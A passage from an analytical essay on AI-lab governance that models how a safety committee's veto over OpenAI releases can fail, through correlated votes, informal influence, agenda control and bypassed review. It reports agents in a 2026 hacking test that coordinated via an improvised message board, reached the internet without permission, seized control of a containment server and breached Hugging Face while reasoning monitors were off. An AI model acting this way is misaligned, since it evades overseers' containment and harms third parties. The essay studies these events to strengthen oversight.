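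Christiano is therefore less likely than most directors to share management's blind spots about loss of control, but some sources of correlation remain. He used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, so he shares some background with its staff. The nonprofit's board, where a large majority of directors hold company seats, appointed him. He will presumably read much the same company briefings as the other members.

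Christiano also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests advanced models. He will recuse himself from all its model evaluations and any matter involving OpenAI. Recusing himself is the proper way to handle the conflict, but it removes what could have been a separate source of evidence.

A rough calculation shows how much the extra seat could matter. Suppose D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman are still on the SSC, as they were in 2024, and that it halts releases by a simple majority. Suppose also that Kolter wants to halt a release, Christiano agrees, and each of the other three, who also sit on the company's board, has a 20% chance of agreeing.

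| How the other three vote | Chance of a halt before Christiano joined | Chance of a halt now |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 49% |
| Together half the time | 15% | 34% |
| Always together | 20% | 20% |

Before September, Kolter needed two of the other three members' votes for a halt. Kolter and Christiano now need only one, which makes a halt almost five times as likely if the three vote independently. If the three always vote together, the new seat makes no difference. Real groups tend to fall in between, and *Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (Zwillinger, 2013) extends the Banzhaf measure to such partly united teams. Its example is how much more unified Senate Republicans would have needed to be in 2013 to match the Democrats' power to end a debate.

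### Appointment rules that reduce correlation

The most useful rule would limit how many members of a safety committee may also sit on the company's board. A majority without company seats could block a release even if all the others voted together. Assuming the SSC has the five members above, OpenAI is one person short of that majority. If D'Angelo, Nakasone or Seligman gave up their company seat, directors who serve only the nonprofit would hold three of the committee's five votes. This would also satisfy the strictest reading of California's deadline, without requiring OpenAI to find anyone new.

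Splitting the power to appoint members would also help. When a board fills its own vacancies, its members tend to choose people they already trust, often for good reasons, which produces a group with similar views. A developer could let an outside scientific body choose one member of its safety committee and a state attorney general choose another. These appointers would have biases too, but probably different ones from each other and from the board.

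A rule against financial ties should cover customers, suppliers and partners as well as employees. For a safety committee, it should also cover personal investments in companies that sell to the developer. An outright ban might exclude too many people who understand the industry. If so, the developer could instead require members with such ties to stand aside from the decisions those ties affect. But if the threshold for a halt is based on the full membership, an absence has the same effect as a vote to release. The committee would then need a substitute member or a threshold that adjusts for absences.

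Long terms that can't be renewed would address the pattern Ma and Khanna found, since a member who can't be reappointed has less reason to please the chair. Kling and colleagues found that the Pirate Party's members approved about 80% of proposals when they first voted and fewer than half once they had a lot of experience. An online party differs from a board, and the few people who voted that often may have been unusual. Still, both findings count against short terms that someone inside the organisation has to renew. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, which could make a dissenting trustee rather easy to replace.

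These rules suit a committee better than a sole veto holder, who has no colleagues to balance. With a sole holder, how well the veto works depends almost entirely on who holds it, so the developer should look for someone with a record of disagreeing with people like its chief executive and turning out to be right.

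## Informal influence: who sways the votes and frames the choice

Two directors who always vote alike may simply agree, or one may be following the other's lead. The tally is the same in both cases, but if the leader changes position, a follower does too, while a director who agreed independently does not. A follower's vote therefore adds to the leader's power, and anyone who measures power from the votes will mistakenly credit it to the follower.

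People also influence a decision well before the vote, by briefing committee members, which shapes what they believe, and by drafting the proposal, which determines their options.

### From inclinations to votes

In 1982, C. Hoede and R. Bakker proposed an index of power that starts with each member's inclination to say yes or no, before any votes are cast. As Rusinowska and de Swart (2007) explain in *On some properties of the Hoede-Bakker index*, an *influence function* turns everyone's inclinations into votes, and the voting rule turns the votes into a decision. A member's score is the share of cases in which the decision matches their inclination, minus the share in which it doesn't, with every pattern of inclinations equally likely. A member whose inclination makes no difference scores zero, because the decision matches it half the time by chance.

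The original formula fails for vetoes because it counts only the cases in which the member is inclined to say yes, on the assumption that reversing everyone's inclination would always reverse the decision. That assumption is wrong if a release needs all three members of a committee, since the release is blocked both when two are in favour and one is against and when one is in favour and two are against. When a given member is inclined to say yes, the release goes ahead in only one of the four possible combinations of the other two members' inclinations. The formula therefore gives each member (1 − 3)/4, or −0.5, as if having a veto were worse than having no say.

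Rusinowska (2010), in *The Hoede-Bakker index modified to the Shapley-Shubik and Holler-Packel indices*, restates a correction that Rusinowska and a colleague had published in 2006. It uses both halves of the cases:

score = (*Y* − *N*) / 2ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of members. *Y* is the number of approvals minus the number of rejections across the patterns in which the member is inclined to say yes, and *N* is the same figure for the patterns in which the member is inclined to say no. For each of the three veto holders, *Y* is 1 − 3 and *N* is 0 − 4, so the score is 2/8, or 0.25, which is also their Penrose-Banzhaf score. If all patterns are equally likely, the corrected index is the chance that reversing one member's inclination would reverse the decision.

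### A committee with a follower

On a five-member committee that decides by majority, each member has a 0.375 chance of casting the deciding vote if members vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no. If one member always follows the chair, the chair controls two votes and decides the outcome unless the other three all vote the same way, which happens in 2 of their 8 possible voting patterns. The chair's chance of being decisive therefore rises to 0.75. Each of the other three is decisive only when the remaining two both disagree with the chair, so their chance falls to 0.25. If a second member also follows the chair, the chair controls three votes and decides every outcome.

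| | Chair | Each follower | Each other member |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 0.375 | no followers | 0.375 |
| One member follows the chair | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Two members follow the chair | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Real followers usually don't follow the chair's vote every time. If the one follower does so half the time and votes independently otherwise, the scores fall midway between the first two rows, at about 0.56 for the chair, 0.19 for the follower and 0.31 for each of the others.

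The full-time follower's vote is decisive in 37.5% of cases, compared with 25% for an independent member, and the follower ends up on the winning side seven times out of eight. An outsider who had only the complete voting record could reasonably conclude that the follower was one of the two most powerful people on the committee, even though the follower's own opinion never counts.

Grabisch and Rusinowska (2010), in *A model of influence in a social network*, therefore study the influence function separately from the voting rule. In one of their examples, a "guru" function, everyone votes as one member is inclined, and in another, a majority function, everyone adopts the view that most of them started with. Both always produce unanimous votes. On the committee of five, the guru scores 1 and the others 0, whereas under the majority function all five score 0.375, the same as with no influence.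 So a long run of 5–0 votes could come from a committee where one member decides every vote or from one where all five have an equal say.

A person with a veto may still follow someone else's wishes. Rusinowska and de Swart imagine a family that goes ahead with a plan only if both parents say yes, which gives the father a veto. Because he always follows the mother, he scores 0 for power and she scores 1, and their paper calls her a "hidden dictator". A director whose right to block releases has no loopholes, but who always does what the chief executive wants, is in the father's position.

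A retired general on a safety committee may be right to defer to a professor of machine learning on a technical question, but the committee then has only one person's judgement to rely on. Suppose, for illustration, that the other three members of OpenAI's SSC had always deferred to Kolter, its chair. Kolter would have scored 1. Now that Christiano has joined, suppose the three follow the two experts when the experts agree, and make up their own minds otherwise. If the committee decides by majority, Kolter and Christiano would each score 0.5 and the other three 0.25 each. Adding a second expert can therefore give power back to the non-experts, who have to decide for themselves when the experts disagree.

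### Who persuaded whom

The index shows who gets their way, but it doesn't always show who influences whom. In another family example, from Grabisch and Rusinowska, two parents and a child vote by majority. The child follows the parents when they agree and otherwise decides alone. All three score 0.5, the same as if the child ignored the parents, because the child only follows them when they already have a majority.

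To capture this, they measure influence directly. When the mother and child start on opposite sides, the child ends up voting the mother's way in half of the cases, so the mother's "possibility" index over the child is 0.5. Her "certainty" index, which counts only the cases in which nobody else shared her view, is 0. Both parents together score 1 on either index. An assessor faces the same difficulty when a director changes position after two colleagues have spoken, since the change alone doesn't show which of them was persuasive or whether it took both. A lone dissent may also be a response to colleagues, because some people react against the views of others, which the pair call opposite influence.

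These scores also assume that members are equally likely to favor approval or rejection, which isn't true of a committee that usually approves. Rusinowska warns that when the probabilities are unequal, the simple version of the index no longer measures decisiveness in general. If all five members are independently inclined to approve 90% of releases, the chair's faithful follower scores 0.76 only because the follower usually wants what everyone else wants. The follower's score returns to zero if we directly count how often reversing one member's inclination would reverse the decision. By that count, having the follower raises the chair's chance of being decisive from about 5% to 27%.

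More elaborate methods need data that outsiders seldom have. Acharya, Mukherjee and Sahoo (2018), in *Approximation of Banzhaf indices and its application to voting games*, add a table of how strongly each voter can sway each of the others. They based their European Union figures on migration between countries, and it is hard to think of an equivalent for a boardroom. Abeltino, Bacaloni and colleagues (2026), in *Power and Control in Complex Networks*, sort the methods for measuring power in networks into six families and find that no framework yet unites them. An assessor should probably use a simpler method, calculating the scores with no influence, then recalculating them with each follower they have reason to suspect to see how much the scores change.

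### People without a vote

The same method can measure the influence of people who have no vote. If two members of the committee of five always follow an outside adviser, the adviser scores 0.75, the two followers score 0 and the other three members score 0.25 each. On the seven-member board where director V had a veto and scored 0.66, a chief executive without a seat would take over V's entire score if V always followed the chief executive.

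Informal influence can also strengthen a safety check. Kolter and Christiano are non-voting observers on OpenAI's company board, so their formal score there is zero. But if several directors wait to hear their view before voting on a launch, they could affect the outcome more than some voting directors do. Likewise, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would in effect decide launches if the chief executive always took its advice. Employees can also influence voters by threatening to resign, though they have no votes.

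Informal influence lasts only as long as the decision-maker is willing to listen. A chief executive who has accepted the advisers' recommendations 20 times can still ignore the next one, and that launch may be the one that matters most. A formal veto is most useful when informal influence has just failed.

### Formal and real authority

A committee with no personal loyalty to management can also follow its lead because management knows more. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. The paper models a superior and a subordinate, and one of its examples is a board and its management.

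1. Each side spends effort to find out which of several projects are good. The subordinate succeeds with probability *e* and the superior with probability *E*. Extra certainty becomes more and more expensive.
2. If informed, the subordinate recommends the project that suits the subordinate best.
3. An informed superior chooses their own favourite. An uninformed superior approves the recommendation, since choosing blindly would be worse.

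The subordinate has real authority when the subordinate is informed and the superior isn't. If *E* and *e* are the probabilities that the superior and the subordinate, respectively, are informed, this happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. In the simplest version of the model, the superior investigates until the marginal cost of raising *E* equals (1 − α*e*)*B*, where α is the probability that both prefer the same project and *B* is the value to the superior of their preferred project. A superior who expects to agree with the subordinate therefore investigates less.

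Suppose a part-time safety committee oversees a management that always knows its own proposals well (*e* = 1). The committee would object to 10 of every 100 launches if it understood them all, but it has time to understand only 20 of the 100 for itself, so it will stop about 2 of the 10. If it would instead object to 20 launches, and the effort needed for extra certainty rises in proportion to the certainty it already has, it will investigate 40 of the 100 and stop about 8 of the 20, four times as many as before. By the same arithmetic, a series of safe launches can weaken the check on the next one, because a committee that comes to trust management investigates less.

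Several features of a typical safety committee make this worse. A director who oversees many subjects has less time for each. When a rival is close behind, delaying a launch does more damage, so there is less time to investigate. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. Committee members may also leave the reading to one another, since a member who reads does all the work but gets only part of the benefit. Adding members can therefore reduce total checking, although it helps if the work is too much for one person.

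A committee that hears only from management has a further problem, because management chooses what to tell it. In the model, a subordinate who doesn't expect the superior to agree does better by keeping quiet, since an informed superior might overrule the proposal. A subordinate with the final say would have less reason to hide anything. This is a real argument against giving a safety body a veto, because managers might tell an advisory body about problems they would hide from one that could block their plans. The answer is probably to keep the veto and make the committee less dependent on what managers volunteer.

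The prediction of rubber-stamping assumes that a project the superior dislikes is at worst worthless, which doesn't suit dangerous models. Aghion and Tirole point out that if one project would do harm, an uninformed superior can withhold approval until the subordinate gives verifiable evidence that the proposal isn't the harmful one. Suppose 1 launch in 20 is harmful, and the committee can't tell which. If a good launch is worth one unit, approving blindly makes sense only if a harmful one does less than 19 units of damage. A model that might help someone cause a catastrophe could easily do far more. The committee then has a good reason to refuse until it sees better evidence, without having to find the flaw itself.

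### Who writes the proposal

Even a fully informed committee may have to choose among options that somebody else selected. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses an official who wants the largest possible budget and needs voters to approve it. The official makes one take-it-or-leave-it proposal. If the voters reject it, spending goes to a fallback level that the official doesn't control. The official therefore proposes the largest budget that a majority still prefers to the fallback. The worse the fallback is for the voters, the larger the budget the official can get.

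Before 1987, an Oregon school district whose voters rejected its proposed budget often fell back to very low spending or none at all. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's budget in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this minimum sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

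Suppose an AI developer's management wants to launch a model immediately. The committee wants eight more weeks of testing and dislikes each week over or under that equally. Management makes one proposal and knows what the committee will accept.

| Delay if the committee refuses | Delays the committee accepts | Management proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | 8 only | 8 weeks |
| 10 weeks | 6 to 10 | 6 weeks |
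| 13 weeks | 3 to 13 | 3 weeks |
| 16 weeks | 0 to 16 | no delay |

The longer a veto would delay a launch, the less testing the committee gets. If refusing a proposal means missing a whole season's launch, the committee may accept almost anything to avoid that, so management can offer less testing. This wouldn't work on a committee that didn't mind delay at all, but company directors generally do mind. The committee would also get its eight weeks if it could amend the proposal, which makes the SSC's power to require particular safety measures more valuable than it looks.

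Whoever sets the agenda can also leave options out, and the Israeli boards in Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's study were almost never shown more than one option. If management proposes releasing a model to everyone, the committee may never consider releasing it first to a few hundred security researchers. It would help to require every launch proposal to include at least one more cautious alternative, detailed enough for the committee to adopt the same day.

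### What an assessor can observe

An assessor can use minutes, drafts and calendars to find out who speaks first, who drafts the papers, who briefs members beforehand, and who changes position during the discussion. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, while allowing for proposals that subordinates never made because they expected to lose. They also suggest looking at whom the decisions benefit and who gets courted. If an executive who wants a launch spends the week before it talking to one committee member and ignores the other four, that member probably has the most influence over the decision.

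The best evidence on the order of speaking and voting comes from the expert committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on new medicines and devices. Their members used to vote one after another but later switched to voting at the same time. *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (Newham and Midjord, 2018) uses this change to study more than ten thousand votes. A version of the work, *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimates that about half of the panelists would vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. The share of votes that were actually insincere would be smaller, since earlier votes often agree with a panelist's own view. These panelists were specialists voting in public on questions in their field, so directors with less expertise may well be more willing to follow earlier votes.

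Having members vote simultaneously doesn't remove the influence of the discussion beforehand. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* examines meetings of a heart-device panel from 1997 to 2005 in which the vote was split. Members whose seats gave them a later turn to speak were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted simultaneously. If late speakers had simply followed earlier ones, they would have joined the majority. The early speakers may have won over the middle of the panel, or some late speakers may have reacted against the emerging consensus.

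The main unknown is what members thought before anyone spoke to them. Minutes don't record private calls, and a member who changed their mind during one will sound independent at the meeting. Interviews help a little, but people don't always know what persuaded them, and few directors would admit to voting as the chair does.

### Getting independent views

The easiest remedy is for members to write down their views before the discussion. Each member would record whether they would release the model, what worries them most and what evidence would change their mind, and send this to the committee's secretary before seeing anyone else's answers. An assessor could then compare these answers with the final votes. Members should remain free to change their minds, but they should add a sentence explaining why. People may cling to a position once they've written it down, which is a reason to ask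 for their doubts as well as a yes or no.

Simultaneous voting also costs nothing. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Takes Several Steps to Strengthen the Advisory Committee Process* reports that the FDA recommended it in draft guidance in 2007 to avoid potential bias. In its guidance on voting procedures, the FDA said it aimed to protect the "integrity, consistency, and utility" of the results. The seating study suggests also changing the speaking order from meeting to meeting, with the chair always last.

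Neither change helps if every member starts from the same management briefing. The committee also needs technical advisers whom it chooses, pays and can dismiss, and who have direct access to the model and to the staff who tested it. These advisers would make it easier for part-time members to find things out, and harder for managers to benefit from withholding information. The committee should have at least two, writing separately, because members could easily all end up following a single trusted adviser.

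## Whether the veto holder is asked in time and knows enough to object

A committee with enough votes, independent-minded members and its own advisers still can't stop a decision that never comes before it. A bypass is a decision that somebody makes without asking the veto holder, or before the veto holder can act. It can happen without bad faith, as when someone on call at a weekend has to decide whether to stop a test, and it may not occur to them that a board committee would want a say.

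A committee can also review a decision without knowing the fact that would have made it object. The veto then fails just as it would if the committee were asked too late, although the minutes will show a proper review.

| How a decision escapes the veto | What evidence would show it |
|---|---|
| Managers class it as outside the committee's scope | A list of the company's major decisions, set against the committee's agendas, with the name of whoever classed each one |
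| Somebody at a lower level takes it | Incident logs that name who authorised each step, and the rule on what they had to pass upwards |
| Somebody takes it before the review | The date of the launch or restart, and the date of the review |
| The committee reviews it without a crucial fact | The committee's papers, compared with what staff knew on that day |

Dates are the easiest of these to check and missing facts the hardest, because a briefing that omits a fact looks complete to anyone who doesn't know the fact. If the voting rule requires the committee's approval, launching without its answer is a breach that an auditor can find. But if the rule only lets the committee halt a launch, the developer can launch without telling the committee and not break the rule.

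### GPT-4 in India, and other launches

Before OpenAI had its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft reviewed models before release. In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified about a gap in that system at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and the company. Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell didn't consider that model a huge risk, but she was concerned about the precedent because OpenAI would need reliable review habits once its models became more powerful.

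Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness, and OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to admit that, in Campbell's "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety is better than that of xAI, the AI company Musk founded. That may well be true, but it doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the model before its launch. TechCrunch also notes that OpenAI publishes evaluations of its models. These are more relevant, because outsiders can compare their dates with launch dates.

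It makes little difference here whether the Deployment Safety Board could refuse a release or only advise against one. Once people in India were using the model, an objection would have meant withdrawing it, which takes more courage and usually more evidence than not releasing it. The model was also launched by Microsoft, not OpenAI, and a veto over a developer's own releases is incomplete if a partner with a copy of the model can release it first.

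The trial produced two more examples, both weaker as evidence. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" that ChatGPT was launched without any communication with the board, according to live coverage by Hayden Field. Few people expected ChatGPT to become so popular, so its makers may honestly have thought the launch too minor to raise with the directors. But a board can't correct such a misjudgement if managers alone decide which decisions are major enough to bring to it.

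The other example concerns GPT-4 Turbo. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that Molo asked David Schizer, a paid expert on nonprofit governance, to assume this was true. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That standard is reasonable, but Schizer's answer is not evidence that Altman did what Molo alleged.

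Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2018 to 2023, said in a video deposition that the company's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. She said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what the chief executive was telling them. A director in that position gets the papers from the person they doubt, so reading them more carefully doesn't help.

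### The Hugging Face incident as a series of decisions

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case because OpenAI published a long technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The New York Times later reported on an earlier warning. DT Next reprinted the story as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

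| When | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Months before | Two employees had emailed executives that tests of new models lacked proper monitoring | Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The message board stayed up |
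| 27 June | On-call responders traced an alert to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | They advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5–7 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal server | OpenAI repaired the server and resumed its hacking tests |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to the agents, then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the test and blocked it from running again |
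| 25 July | The investigation was under way | OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

People at OpenAI had noticed the message board at least twice before July. Yet by OpenAI's own account, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board, or grasp its significance, when they dealt with the damaged server. If someone had asked the SSC on 6 July to approve the restart, even a completely honest briefing from those leaders would have described a broken server and a sensible repair, and the committee would probably have agreed.

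OpenAI has not said who approved the restart, and no public evidence shows that anyone asked the SSC about it. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement about the attack, on 21 July, that it was regularly briefing the SSC on the new controls, and the same page describes the committee as overseeing the company's review. Both statements concern the period after OpenAI had discovered its part in the attack. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that it did not know whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures, and asked OpenAI to disclose this.

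On-call staff, not a part-time board committee, have to decide whether an alert on a Saturday justifies stopping a test. The restart was different, because agents had just taken over a server that was supposed to help contain them, and OpenAI had two days to ask the committee.

The restart may also not have been covered by the OpenAI policy that carries legal penalties. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Not For Private Gain points out that the company's Preparedness Framework covers models in internal use, but that its newer Frontier Governance Framework, the one with legal penalties, largely covers models released to outsiders.

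How OpenAI labeled the incident probably affected who looked at the evidence. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that OpenAI at first understood it mainly as a security problem, and only later as one of misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend. California's agreement with OpenAI covers both safety and security, so the label shouldn't have changed the SSC's rights. But a security engineer looking for an intruder may see only an overloaded server where an alignment researcher would see agents leaving each other notes. Employees quoted by DT Next said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved.

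CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes the state's lawsuit as alleging that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs. If leaders missed a sign, information needs to reach them more reliably, but if they saw it and ignored it, someone above them needs to be able to see it too. The message board looks like a sign that leaders missed. The employees' emails, if the Times's sources are right, look like a warning that executives ignored.

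The employees also seem to have been right. OpenAI had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but it wasn't running on the tests involved. The company later concluded that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that some early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, while the summary it published the same day uses "should", which seems fairer.

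OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Times that the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but recognises "a need to move faster". Pusateri said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new procedure reverses the default that applied on 27 June. When the most severe kind of alert goes off, responders should now pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also building tools that would end a test if nobody answers the alert. It has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it.

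These are good changes, and they leave the first half hour to staff, the only people who can act that quickly. But OpenAI describes the SSC's role as general oversight, and the published plan doesn't include the committee in the chain of alerts or give it a say over restarts. The committee could learn of the next restart only after something has gone wrong, as it may have with the last one.

Warnings did seem to travel further by the autumn. In late September OpenAI said that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns, which evidently reached someone who could act on them. The company had recently found that its latest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet. A review turned up other cases that its monitoring had missed, and staff could not have passed those on before they were detected.

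On 16 September OpenAI also published a framework for disclosing such incidents, promising to lean towards transparency even when it isn't sure that an incident matters. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, a Reuters story, notes that AI companies had often disclosed these incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them. Public disclosure is a useful fallback for an overseer, but a poor substitute for being told directly before the restart.

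### Who does the reading for the SSC

California's attorney general counts at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). If each incident took four hours to understand, a committee member would need 320 hours, or eight working weeks, to review them all. The members are part-time directors, and most have demanding jobs elsewhere.

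They may have nobody to help them. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit had hired people to run its grantmaking but had no chief executive. The company must provide the nonprofit with personnel and resources at no cost, under an agreement that is not public. The SSC might therefore borrow OpenAI employees when it needs them, but those employees would be checking the work of the people who decide their pay.

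Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Taylor was answering a question about safety research, so the remark is weaker evidence than the coalition suggests, though it does fit the pattern of hiring.

OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to the finding about staff. The one clear improvement since the finding is that Paul Christiano joined the committee that same month. He can read a technical incident report without help, which is valuable, but a part-time director can't do the work of a staff.

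### The dismissal of three safety researchers

A committee without staff depends heavily on employees who are willing to speak up. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Zvi, all three had been closely involved with a report on the Hugging Face incident by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models.

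The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI accused the three researchers of a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

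An outsider can't tell who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. A company that builds models capable of serious hacking has good reasons to enforce confidentiality, even against people with good intentions. But how enforcement affects what overseers learn depends on which account the remaining employees believe, and they can't see the investigation either.

The effect could be proportionally largest for facts that few people know. Suppose each employee who knows something alarming has a 20% chance of telling the SSC, and a dismissal halves this to 10%. If ten people know and decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks falls from 89% to 65%. If only two know, it falls from 36% to 19%. These figures are invented, but early warnings tend to start with one or two people, as the sighting in May did.

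OpenAI could limit the damage without conceding anything about the three dismissals. It could state in writing that telling the SSC about a safety concern never breaches confidentiality, and notify the committee before dismissing anyone on a safety team. The committee would then hear the employee's side in time to act on it.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators who work within the company are another way round a management briefing. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and on 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would do so too. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four groups for a first phase. Zvi sets out the terms:

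- Apollo Research is placing six people at OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It had asked to study internal incidents as well, with Hugging Face as an example.
- Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
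- Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

All four are credible choices, and OpenAI presents the arrangement as meeting its commitments under an accord with the White House. But the evaluators have far less access than employees do. They can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Balesni recalled that external auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access in the week of the dismissals, despite Altman's pledge.

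The more serious gap for a veto is that none of the evaluators is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is how an evaluator would discover a bypass. They study models, but the failures from May to July were mostly cases where someone had information and didn't pass it on.

Apollo's terms give it more freedom to publish than one might expect. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, but can't request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. These limits wouldn't need to apply to a confidential copy for the SSC, whose members must already protect the company's secrets. OpenAI could send the committee every evaluator's full report on the day management receives it.

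### Multiplying the chances

When a developer makes a decision that an informed committee ought to stop, the veto works only if somebody asks the committee in time, the committee has the key fact, and enough members object to block the decision.

chance that the veto acts = chance of being asked × chance of having the key fact, if asked × chance of objecting decisively, if asked and informed

Suppose, for illustration, that these chances are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. Their product is 0.2, so even a perfectly worded veto would be used in only one bad case in five.

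| Change | Chance that the veto acts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| The committee is always asked | 0.25 |
| The committee always has the key fact | 0.40 |
| An informed committee always objects decisively | 0.40 |
| All three chances rise to 0.9 | 0.73 |

With these numbers, improving the veto holder's information helps more than guaranteeing that someone asks. Asking mattered more for the restart of 7 July if nobody asked the SSC, because the first factor was then zero and neither better briefings nor braver members would have helped.

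The three chances must be conditional, as the formula states, or the result will be too optimistic. Suppose a fully informed committee would block 50 of 100 bad cases. If managers withhold 20 cases because they correctly expect an objection, only 30 of the remaining 80 would provoke one. If the committee has the key fact half the time, it blocks 15 cases, not the 20 that multiplying the unconditional chances (80%, 50% and 50%) would predict.

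A dangerous project usually involves several decisions that the committee could veto. The Hugging Face incident had at least three, in late May, on 27 June and on 7 July. If the committee had an independent one-in-five chance of vetoing each, the chance of it vetoing at least one would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. But the same gap in knowledge affected all three, so the true figure would be closer to 20%.

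### Duties that would raise each chance

| To raise the chance of | A developer could |
|---|---|
| Being asked | Notify the committee within a day of any escape from containment, require its consent before restarting, bind partners to the same review, and send it a monthly list of decisions classed as outside its scope |
| Having the key fact | Give it full-time staff who can read incident logs and test results directly, unedited reports from outside evaluators, and a protected channel for employees |
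| Objecting decisively | Require a written opinion from its staff and one evaluator before each major vote, and let any single member pause a decision for three days while the others meet |

A committee that receives every alert will soon stop reading them, so it should receive only those above a set severity. The committee should set that threshold itself, because managers who control it can once again decide what the committee hears. A member who objects to everything could abuse the three-day pause. Limiting each member to two or three pauses a year would limit the abuse and would still have allowed a pause for the July restart.

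Staff should probably come first, because they would raise all three chances. They would notice decisions that nobody had put on the agenda, find facts missing from the briefing, and tell members plainly when the evidence justified an objection. Two people reading the incident log every morning might have found the message board by the end of June, leaving them a week to ask about it before the tests resumed.

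## Whether a decision holds after the vote: OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Five days later he was back in the job, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. They had used a power to dismiss, not a veto, and they weren't trying to stop any particular release. The case is still relevant to vetoes because a chief executive can order a launch that a committee has blocked. The committee's allies then have to go to court, which is slow, or dismiss whoever gave the order. If they can't keep that person from being reinstated, management can treat the veto as advice.

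### Four votes out of six

Three of the board's six members worked for OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (its president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outsiders. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to remove Altman.

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) contains the nonprofit's January 2016 bylaws, which make every director also a "member". Members can remove a director with or without cause. They can do this in writing, without a meeting or notice, if the number who sign would be enough to win a vote with every member present. With six members, that takes four signatures. The board can act in writing only if every director signs, and its meetings normally require at least 48 hours' notice.

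Four people could therefore dismiss a chief executive without warning, in two steps. They would first sign as members to remove Altman and Brockman from the board. The four would then be the whole board, so their signatures would be unanimous, and they could immediately remove Altman as an officer. It isn't clear that they followed exactly these steps, but Fortune (2023) reported that Brockman, despite being chair, didn't know about the meeting beforehand.

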